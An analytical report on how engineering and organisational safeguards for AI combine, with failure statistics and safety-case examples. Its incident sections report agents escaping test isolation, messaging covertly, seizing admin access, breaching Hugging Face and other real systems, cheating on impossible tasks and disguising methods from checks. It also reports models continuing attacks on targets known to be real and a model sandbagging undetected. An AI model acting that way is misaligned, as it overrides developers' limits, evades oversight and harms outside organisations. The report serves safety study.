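The evidence is too thin to rank the two kinds of measure overall, but it supports some judgements about particular risks. The last column below is an assessment based on the evidence so far, not a measured result.

| Risk | Main engineering measures | Main organisational measures | Which probably reduces the risk more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Filters, data filtering, refusal training | Customer checks, decisions about open release | Engineering while the parameters stay private; the release decision for open-weight models |
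| Accident | Limited permissions, reversible actions, automatic blocks | Incident reporting, staged release, staff training | Engineering for known failures; organisation for unexpected ones |
| Theft of a model | Encryption, limits on outgoing data | Staff vetting, approval by two people | Neither alone |
| Model acting against instructions | Confinement, monitors, limits on tools | Outside assessment, decisions to delay or stop | Engineering for containment; organisation where detection is unreliable |

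A company that keeps its model's parameters private can reduce misuse by filtering every request, which no team of reviewers could do. Filters help most when the harmful content is easy to define, as with biological weapons. Users can remove safeguards from an open-weight model, so the decision whether to publish the parameters matters more than most of the safeguards. Customer checks also help, but the experts in the 2024 survey doubted that these checks would stop governments or other advanced attackers.

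If an AI agent might accidentally delete a customer's database, the simplest protection is to deny it permission to delete anything. This is close to the workplace cases in which engineering does best, because the hazard is known and the user wants the protection to work. However, an agent with fewer permissions can do less useful work, and restrictions don't help with a failure that nobody has imagined. A report from another company or a small first release may reveal such a failure, and engineers can then build a protection. Harmful bias is harder to detect, because it may appear only across thousands of individually plausible decisions.

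Someone who steals a model by copying its parameters can run it without the company's filters, so preventing theft protects many other safeguards. If the parameters fill 1 terabyte and the servers that hold them can send out at most 1 megabyte per second, copying them all would take more than 11 days, which gives security staff time to notice. But the limit fails if one employee can remove it without anyone else's approval. Requiring two people to approve such changes helps, although a participant in the 2024 workshop pointed out that this can fail if the company has not vetted both of them properly. One expert in the survey called strong information security a "bare minimum". Several said that its value depends on how much more dangerous the private model is than those anyone can already download.

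When a model acts against instructions, confinement and limited access to tools can reduce the harm even if nobody understands why it misbehaves. Several experts in the survey thought that limits on autonomy and tools could greatly reduce the most serious risks, but they expected commercial pressure against such limits. Monitors are less dependable, because GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests without being detected when testers told it to. If a developer cannot tell whether its monitors work, delaying or stopping the model may reduce the risk more than adding another monitor. But that decision usually depends on test results, so a model that can hide its behaviour from engineers can also mislead the people who decide whether to release it.

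## How much protection do several measures give together?

Several measures can protect less than their number suggests, because one problem may defeat more than one of them. In the Swiss cheese picture of defence in depth, each measure is a slice with holes, and harm occurs only when the holes in all the slices line up. Adding slices therefore helps much more when their holes are in unrelated places than when every slice has a hole in the same place.

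Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider two extremes for ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, meaning that one failure does not change the chance of the others, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the safeguards always fail together, the combined failure rate is 10 per cent, the same as for one safeguard.

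### What a common cause does to the numbers

Suppose three filters each miss 10 per cent of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, 0.1 per cent of dangerous requests get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If they all miss the same requests, 10 per cent get past. Real safeguards lie somewhere between these extremes.

Now suppose that a tenth of each filter's failures have a cause that defeats all three together. This common cause lets through 1 per cent of dangerous requests, and each filter independently misses a further 9 per cent. The share that gets through is:

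0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107, or 1.07 per cent

If three filters each miss 10 per cent of cases, including 1 per cent that all three miss for a common reason, together they miss about 1.07 per cent (0.01 + 0.09³). That is more than ten times the 0.1 per cent they would miss if their failures were independent, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. Adding a fourth filter with the same weakness lowers the total only to about 1.01 per cent (0.01 + 0.09⁴). Halving the common cause lowers it to about 0.59 per cent (0.005 + 0.095³), even with three filters that each still miss 10 per cent.

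Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model and use it for redundant equipment. The factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes the model as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply it to AI systems that check other AI systems. They cite a β of about 0.5 to 5 per cent for electronic equipment of varied design, and estimate a β of up to 46 per cent from a study of AI judges. The table shows what these values would mean for filters that each miss 10 per cent.

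| Failures with a common cause (β) | Gets past three filters | Gets past four filters | Reduction from the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 0.01% | 90% |
| 5% | 0.59% | 0.51% | 13% |
| 10% | 1.07% | 1.01% | 6% |
| 46% | 4.62% | 4.60% | 0.3% |

The model crudely assumes that a common cause defeats all three safeguards, although a real one might defeat only two. It also needs a value for β, which nobody has measured well for AI safeguards. The 46 per cent is the highest value that fits the correlations between the judges. A much lower value could also fit, because correlations between pairs do not show how often all the judges fail together.

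### Why safeguards fail together

Safeguards often share training data. For example, if the written rules behind Anthropic's filters omit a danger, every classifier's training may omit it too. Safeguards can also share a model. Ghanem and Al-Bander expect that if hostile text deceives an AI agent, it will also deceive a monitor from the same model family, because both are likely to have the same weaknesses.

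*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, recommends protective barriers that measure different physical quantities or use different technologies and power sources. A rough equivalent in AI would be to combine one safeguard that monitors a model's text, another that monitors its activations and a third that limits what the model can do.

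Different safeguards can still fail together, because some cases are hard for all of them. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Organisational causes can defeat several safeguards at once, even if the safeguards have nothing technical in common. For example, if one wrong setting switched off every filter for just under four days a year, it would add about 1 percentage point to the average miss rate, as much as the common cause in the example above. A launch deadline can cut short the tests of all the safeguards. If one team runs everything, its mistaken idea of what attackers will try can weaken the filter, the monitor and the test meant to expose weaknesses in both.

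### How independent are AI systems' errors?

The most detailed measurements come from AI judges, models that grade or label text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the two sentences in each pair were related. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 would mean no association and 1 would mean identical errors. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

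9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Because the right answers came from a poll of people, some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the majority. That cannot be the main explanation, because the panel was worth only about two independent votes on another test whose answers did not come from a poll.

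Using models from different companies did not remove the correlation between them. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the style of instructions did not remove the shared errors. Using more copies of one model helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), going from one copy of a small model to five raised accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent.

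The problem of shared errors may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Human judges were more independent of one another. Kohli estimates that ten people were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, but that is still about twice as many as the AI panel. This supports including people among the checks.

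### Tests of safeguards themselves

If two safeguards miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same requests, and their failures have correlation ρ, the share that gets past both is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two safeguards each miss 10 per cent of cases and have the judges' correlation of 0.39, both will miss the same case 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09, or about 4.5 per cent, of the time, compared with 1 per cent if their misses were independent. The correlation between safeguards may differ from that between judges, however.

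Cunningham and colleagues offer some encouraging evidence from Anthropic's filters. They compared a probe with two outside classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests. The probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. They conclude that a probe and an outside classifier make more independent errors than two outside classifiers do. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and took less computing.

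The probe was trained on part of the same data as the outside classifiers, so its advantage presumably came from reading the main model's activations. But lower correlation does not mean independence, and a danger missing from the shared data could still get past both. The attacks were also recorded earlier, so someone trying to defeat the combination might find a weakness that neither classifier showed against them.

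Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked seven safeguards separately and compared which harmful requests got through. Their main target was Vicuna, a small open-weight model from 2023. Leaving out the strongest safeguard, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These figures alone are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model also had a correlation of 0.62. Some requests were easier to get answered than others, and this accounted for 71 per cent of the association between safeguards. The researchers could not show that any pair shared a weakness beyond this, and they did not show that any pair was independent.

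They then attacked combinations of safeguards directly. The separate tests had suggested that attacks on 47 per cent of the harmful requests would succeed against the six weaker safeguards together. In the direct test the figure was 57 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the best of the six alone. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member. The failure rate was 3.0 per cent with the strongest safeguard alone and 2.3 per cent with all seven, a difference too small to be sure of.

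The combination was also almost unusable. With all seven safeguards, the model refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 8 when unprotected, and 23 of the 83 were requests that no safeguard had refused by itself. These results are better evidence about stacking weak safeguards than about combining strong ones, since five of the seven did little or nothing against the main attack. They are still a good reason to test the whole combination for needless refusals as well as for resistance to attacks.

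### Why average miss rates mislead

A miss rate is an average over the requests that testers chose, but an attacker can look for a type that gets through and send only that. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's filters blocked all 100 attacks of one type and none of the 100 attacks of another. Its miss rate across both types was 50 per cent, but it would be 100 per cent against an attacker who used only the second type.

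The strongest safeguard's performance also depended on the type of attack. It let through 3 per cent of the main type but 19 per cent of another, even though the researchers put only a thirtieth as much search effort into the second type. A developer who multiplies average miss rates to estimate the protection from several filters may get a figure that holds for ordinary traffic but is far too optimistic about a determined attacker.

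Safeguards give less protection against attackers who can try repeatedly. A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, published before the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), found that sophisticated attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten tries. If each try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be only 6.7 per cent (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5), and a company could truthfully report either figure for the same model.

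### Do alignment methods share weaknesses?

Dung and Mai checked seven methods for making a model follow human intentions against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that pretends to be aligned during training. They judged that reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and training a strong model on a weaker one's answers would fail under almost all the same conditions. These three methods are cheap to add to current models, so developers have an incentive to combine the methods whose failures overlap most.

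Two other techniques, representation engineering and debate, seemed to complement each other. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity, as circuit breaking does, and seemed vulnerable to only two of the seven conditions. One was early deception, which debate might expose by having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. The other was that a model might apply its safety training in dangerous ways in new situations, a weakness debate shared. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on argument rather than experiments, and they knew of no highly capable general-purpose model that developers had trained with debate.

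In AISI's 2026 work on oversight, Taylor similarly recommends that developers keep their most informative monitoring methods out of training and use them as separate checks. A check is separate only if it is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the methods used in training. Research into which monitoring methods tend to fail together is among the work he would most like to see, so developers cannot yet look up the answer.

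### When is an organisational measure worth more than another technical one?

In the example with a β of 10 per cent, a fourth filter stops about 6 per cent of the dangerous requests that get past the first three. Another measure at the same cost is worth more if it stops a larger share of them. It need not be very reliable, as long as it fails for different reasons than the filters do. Human reviewers who caught half of what the three filters missed would lower the share of dangerous requests that get through from 1.07 to about 0.54 per cent.

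But the reviewers have to see those requests. If they read only what the filters flag, they will catch none of the requests the filters miss. If they read a random 1 per cent of traffic and spot half of the dangerous requests in it, they will stop only 0.5 per cent of what the filters miss, and the fourth filter is the better choice. To do better than that filter, they would have to read about 12 per cent of all traffic, which is unrealistic for a service with millions of users. Human review is more practical for less frequent decisions, such as whether to release a model or change a safeguard's settings.

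An organisational measure helps most when it removes an organisational common cause. Suppose wrong settings account for half of the common cause in the example, and a rule that a second person must approve every change prevents them. The total falls to about 0.57 per cent (0.005 + 0.09³), lower than any number of similar filters could bring it. If the common cause is instead a gap in shared training data, the approval rule will not help, and the developer should add a safeguard that is trained on different data or uses a different signal. If the filters fail independently, a fourth one stops 90 per cent of what the first three miss, which is more than most reviewers could stop.

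Engineering and organisational measures sometimes make each other more valuable. Ghanem and Al-Bander modelled an audit of an AI agent that checks invoices, using inputs they chose rather than measured. They assumed that a checker from the agent's own model family would share 90 per cent of the agent's failures, and that an internal team would report 60 per cent of the faults it found and an outside firm 90 per cent.

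| Who runs the audit | Checker from the same model family | Checker built on different technology |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | 5.9% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm | 8.9% | 77.3% |

Each percentage is the chance that the audit finds and reports a fault, in this case a problem that hostile text has made the agent overlook. Hiring the outside firm multiplies that chance by 1.5 with either checker. This adds 26 percentage points with the different checker but only 3 with the similar one, so a company should replace the similar checker before hiring the firm.

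## Which measures failed in the incidents of 2026?

Calculations about combined safeguards assume that each one either works or fails. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety who co-led the experiment with 27 versions of a program, argues that this misses many accidents. Every part can work as designed while the system becomes dangerous, because nobody has ruled out a harmful combination of conditions or can detect it.

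### Accidents as failures of control

Dobbe applies Leveson's work to AI. Leveson's analysis starts with hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. In a laboratory that tests how well AI agents can hack, one hazard is that an agent can reach a stranger's computer. This is a hazard even if the agent never tries to. Designers turn it into a constraint that no agent under test may have a route to an outside system.

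A person, a program or a committee then has to enforce the constraint. This controller needs a goal, a way to act on the system, feedback about its state and an accurate idea of how it behaves. Leveson argues that accidents often happen because that idea is wrong. The controller may then do something unsafe, fail to do something necessary, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late.

Dobbe illustrates this with a 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot did not brake for a lorry crossing the road and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla stressed that drivers had to stay attentive. The US National Transportation Safety Board accepted that both drivers had made errors, but it also found that the car's design allowed long periods of inattention and that the automation could not identify a crossing lorry. An inquiry limited to the driver's mistake would have left both problems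 in place.

### A hazard analysis of an AI laboratory

Leveson's method for finding such problems before an accident is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied it to a generic AI developer whose staff use an AI agent to write code. Their study appeared in June, shortly before the break-in at Hugging Face. In simplified form, the analysis went as follows:

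1. They listed the losses that the company would find unacceptable, such as losing control of its own code and infrastructure.
2. They identified hazards that could lead to those losses. One is that the safeguards do not match what the model can actually do.
3. They turned each hazard into constraints. If a model outgrows its safeguards, for example, the company must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.
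4. They drew a diagram of who controls what. An oversight team and an engineer control the agent, the agent changes the code, and feedback flows back up.
5. They asked how each control action could go wrong. The oversight team might shut down an agent too late, because the warning arrived late or because the company's procedure for deciding was slow.

Neither cause in the last step involves a broken part. The monitor works, the shutdown command works, and the harm happens in between.

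The researchers also used two related methods. In the first, they treated companies' published safety frameworks as design documents and looked for gaps, which produced about 50 findings. The frameworks described technical controls such as access limits and monitoring in some detail. They also named someone who could widen a model's deployment, but did not name anyone with the authority to pause or restrict it.

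The second method is to look for ways ordinary work can weaken good controls. Staff may grant more and more exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, and review a growing number of changes without adding reviewers. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards at once. A new model can immediately have the same effect if the company tuned its monitors to the old one. Reviewers may also read the agent's explanation of its code first and then check the code against it, which makes their review less independent.

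Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not confirm that any of these problems exist at a real company. A name may be missing only because the company has not published it. Other analysts could have drawn a different diagram, and some of the scenarios came from language models. The resulting list of things to check is not ranked by likelihood or severity. The method for studying ordinary work also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, which proved false within weeks.

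### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not intend to release. It had switched off the filters it uses for customers because they would have hidden the models' full ability. Isolation was therefore the main barrier. Each agent ran in a closed environment without direct internet access and could fetch software only through an internal service.

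OpenAI published a technical report in August that gives this sequence:

| Date | Signal or decision |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving messages for one another on the internal service |
| 26 May | Agents use the service to reach the internet. Around this time an internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a hacking test, and on-call responders advise that the test need not stop |
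| 5 July | The service has crashed. Responders find that agents have gained administrator-level control of it, take it offline and cancel the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | After two days of repairs, OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, through a different and previously unknown flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own infrastructure starts a new investigation |
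| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and stops the tests |

Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI knew about it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Dubach, who summarises Hugging Face's account on his website, says the company cut off the attack on 13 July. By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

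On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected, and Hugging Face confirmed that an intruder had taken the same ones. Without the attack on its own systems, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its part in the Hugging Face attack.

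Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signals and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The clearest case is the alert of 27 June. Staff received it and understood roughly what was happening, but the tests continued, even though stopping them required no new technology.

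Leveson warns against judging operators by what investigators learned later. That applies to the people on call that day, since suspicious network activity may look normal during a hacking test. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend. OpenAI had just found that agents controlled an important internal service, and it had disclosed the flaw to the service's maker. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that agents were using the service to communicate, or understand why that mattered. They repaired the known faults but not the larger hazard, which was that many agents were connected to one shared service.

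The signals in May may also have mattered because they were already visible while the unauthorised communication was developing. OpenAI trained the research model during the period when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. It later checked one of the training runs behind the model and found that serious unauthorised communication had risen sharply. OpenAI thinks the behaviour spread from exercises that rewarded agents for working together.

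In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents on behalf of METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they looked for ways to cheat. They attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked, although they recognised that this was outside their task. They also tried to disguise their methods to get past a check that OpenAI had never built.

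Wijk and colleagues could not establish why many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, so Hugging Face's response may not be the only reason the attack faded. Their inquiry did not cover the training incidents in May or how OpenAI investigated. Outsiders have examined the agents' actions in some detail, but the account of how staff responded comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

### Anthropic's open test environments

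OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs.

Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests, had supplied the environments. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, and Anthropic told the models that they had none. The connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so the agents did not have to defeat any barrier to get out. Anthropic, like OpenAI, had intentionally left its cyber filters off.

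The earliest of these three incidents happened in April, and nobody noticed until Anthropic began its review on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all cyber tests that day, identified the three incidents the next day and notified those affected on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it could reach at first had detected the intrusion. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

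That criticism seems fair for the monitoring Anthropic had at the time. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. For most high-risk tests, it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In April Anthropic had started a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, so it was not neglecting security in general. But the effort did not cover tests, especially those run by outside suppliers.

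The first scan also missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's own measures did little to limit the harm. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and it ran on 15 real systems. The site's own security tools removed it after about an hour. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. But when Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued, so the stop may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but continued. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

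In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and that they acted recklessly. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real did not change its behaviour much until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements about what they believed.

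The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a supply-chain problem because one partner built all four tests. This explains the open connection, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. It does not explain why a model attacked a company it knew was real. That behaviour needs a different remedy, since a better contract with the supplier would not change it.

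The organisational failures may have affected the models' behaviour through training. Anthropic suspects that the models became reckless partly because some training tasks rewarded cheating or could not be solved honestly. Its automated monitors had flagged such tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms. To test this explanation, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its environment and attacked outside systems. This result makes the explanation plausible, but Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's reasoning.

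### AISI's own tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in the same month, although it had not intended to isolate its agents from the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models with internet access and with some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do. According to Pinsent Masons, AISI listed five factors that may have contributed, including that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

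Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which dates the activity to 25–28 July. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm outside its systems. Cyber Daily reports that the actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and began investigating within an hour. The same day, AISI ended the tests, quarantined the environments and disabled access to the models. An engineering measure detected the problem and people with the authority to stop the tests acted on it, but detection came three days after the activity began. The tests had started four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so disclosure alone did not lead AISI to close the connection or set clearer limits.

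### OpenAI's network escape in September

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past the company's network controls and sent a query to an outside chatbot. An alert came within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By 25 September OpenAI had announced a much wider pause in work with its most capable models.

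The network barrier failed in both of OpenAI's cases, but the response was much faster in the second. In July, 11 days passed between the agents regaining internet access and the alert that exposed them. The tests ended 23 days after the dismissed alert of 27 June. In September, a person was looking at the problem within about 18 minutes. OpenAI had rebuilt its monitoring in between, so better software explains part of the improvement. But staff had also received an alert in June, and by September they had a clearer reason to treat one as an emergency.

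The comparison has limits. One agent sending a query is much easier to stop than hundreds that share tools and credentials, and the September account comes from OpenAI, which had a strong incentive to show that its response had improved.

### Technical and organisational failures

The table is an interpretation of these accounts. The investigators did not classify the failures in this way.

| Case | Technical failure | Organisational failure | What limited the harm |
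|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Agents escaped through a shared internal service | Staff let tests continue after an alert and resumed them after a serious compromise | Hugging Face contained the intrusion; many runs also ended |
| Anthropic, found in July and August | Test environments had an open internet connection | Neither company verified the isolation; Anthropic mostly sampled transcripts afterwards | A public site removed the malicious software; one model stopped |
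| AISI, July | Nothing blocked harmful actions online | AISI allowed internet access without stating what was forbidden | The attempts failed; staff noticed outgoing data and ended the tests |
| OpenAI, September | An agent got past network controls | None clear from the published account | A quick alert, human review and the end of the run |

Technical barriers failed or were missing in all four cases, but the first three also involved a human decision to remove filters that would normally protect outsiders. There was a good reason for this, since a test with filters on cannot measure what a model is able to do. But removing them made safety depend more on the remaining barrier, and nobody added enough protection to compensate.

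The most useful correction differs by case. Anthropic could have prevented its incidents by checking automatically, before each test, that the environment was closed. For AISI, written limits would have been an easy first step, although a reckless model might have ignored them. OpenAI could have stopped its tests on 27 June, but that would have helped only if it had kept them stopped until it understood how the agents were communicating. All three could also have made sure that every task had a solution, because several agents at OpenAI and Anthropic began looking elsewhere when they could not complete their task.

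Leveson counts culture among the controls on a system because it affects whether people report a problem and whether anyone acts on the report. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI and made allegations about the company's culture, but these are not findings. OpenAI's August report explains its slow response differently. It says the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into the company's existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that responding required several specialist teams. OpenAI has promised to define who can pause a test. Unclear authority and a culture that discourages interruptions could both lead someone to let a test continue, and the published sequence of events is not enough to distinguish between them.

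### What four cases cannot show

These four cases, like the news articles about AI failures, leave out incidents that safeguards prevented, so they cannot show how often engineering or organisational measures work. They also come from tests and training, mostly with customer filters switched off, so they provide little evidence of how well those filters protect the public.

The available rates are hard to compare. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 1 run in 12. AISI allowed internet access in its tests, whereas Anthropic's total covers every run in which the company thought access was possible. The tasks and models also differed, and AISI counted failed attempts.

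Hindsight also makes a missed alert look more obvious than it was. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI's staff dismissed 500 alerts in a year and were right about 499. Dismissing the alert of 27 June would still have been a serious mistake, but a rule to stop every test after an alert would have caused 499 needless interruptions. If staff had been right about only 400, the rule would look much more reasonable. OpenAI's account of the incident includes only the alerts that turned out to matter.

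Outside inquiries could supply some of the missing evidence. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. Most of these questions are about the model, and Leveson's approach would add questions about who received each warning, what they believed was happening and whether they could stop it. METR's agreement with Anthropic should make such questions easier to ask, because it runs for at least eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information.

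Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers regularly report how much activity their monitors cover and how long staff take to act on an alert. Companies could publish totals and give the details to an auditor in confidence, since the details might help an attacker. If they included the alerts that staff dismissed, the auditor could also study near misses that never become public.

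## How are the two kinds combined in practice?

OpenAI's software detected suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff who received the alert let the test continue. A developer can look for such gaps in advance by writing down what each safeguard should achieve, what evidence supports it and what people must do if it fails. This can be done in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

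### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim about a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context", so a case for a chatbot does not cover the same model once it can send company email. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risk, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone can judge the claim.

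The argument connects the evidence to the claim. A test may show that a filter blocked 95 of 100 attacks, but the argument has to show why the other five are tolerable. Finally, someone has to accept or reject the case. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, describes the method as a way to demonstrate safety to decision-makers, such as a company's board or a regulator. Safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power, according to *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*.

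In 2024, AISI published a template for "inability" arguments, which try to show that a model cannot do something dangerous. These arguments rest mainly on test results. Once a model has the dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will work, and most safeguards need people to maintain them. AISI published an example of this kind of argument, for misuse safeguards, in 2025.

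### A short case for releasing a model behind a filter

Suppose a company wants to offer a new model through its own online service. Tests without the filter show that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, so the company cannot argue that the model is incapable of this. It instead claims that offering the filtered model for the next six months will not create an unacceptable risk of this kind. The figures in this example are invented.

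| Step in the argument | Technical evidence before release | Promise about what people will do |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers need a long time to get past the filter | The fastest successful attack in paid tests took 30 hours | Re-test every three months and after any change to the model or filter |
| The company will stop an attacker before then | The monitor flagged every test attacker within 2 hours | Someone on call will read each flag and close the account within 4 hours |
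| Nobody can avoid the filter by copying the model | The servers limit how much data can leave | Two vetted people must approve any change to the limit |
| The company will not keep using a failed safeguard | Engineers can withdraw the model within minutes | A named manager will withdraw it if a re-test finds a much faster attack |

The company expects to close an attacker's account within 6 hours (2 + 4), which leaves 24 hours to spare. But if nobody is on call at weekends, a flag raised at 6 p.m. on Friday waits 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. The attacker then has 65 hours, so the argument no longer holds, even though the filter and monitor work as they did in the tests.

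New evidence can also defeat the argument. AISI's testers needed about six hours to break the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If someone found a way to break this filter in six hours, the company would have no time to spare even with staff on call. It could then suspend flagged accounts automatically, which would replace part of the staffing promise with an engineering measure but also lock out some innocent customers.

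The person who decides should not have built the model or written the case. She can accept the case, reject it or approve something narrower, such as a release to vetted users only. She should examine the promises as carefully as the tests, for instance by asking to see the weekend rota. Her approval should expire after six months, because the claim covers only that period.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

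The worked example concerns a release, but OpenAI's agents caused harm in July before any release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions.

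OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity. By November, it was describing safety cases as a process that requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It said this process slowed releases but gave it more confidence.

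The work of Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, shows what the claims in such a case might look like. Mowshowitz quotes the four that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
- Demanding tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

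The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model can subvert its developer without leaving readable evidence, a clean record of internal use shows very little. This is a serious problem for GPT-6 Astra, because its reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### Four layers across three stages

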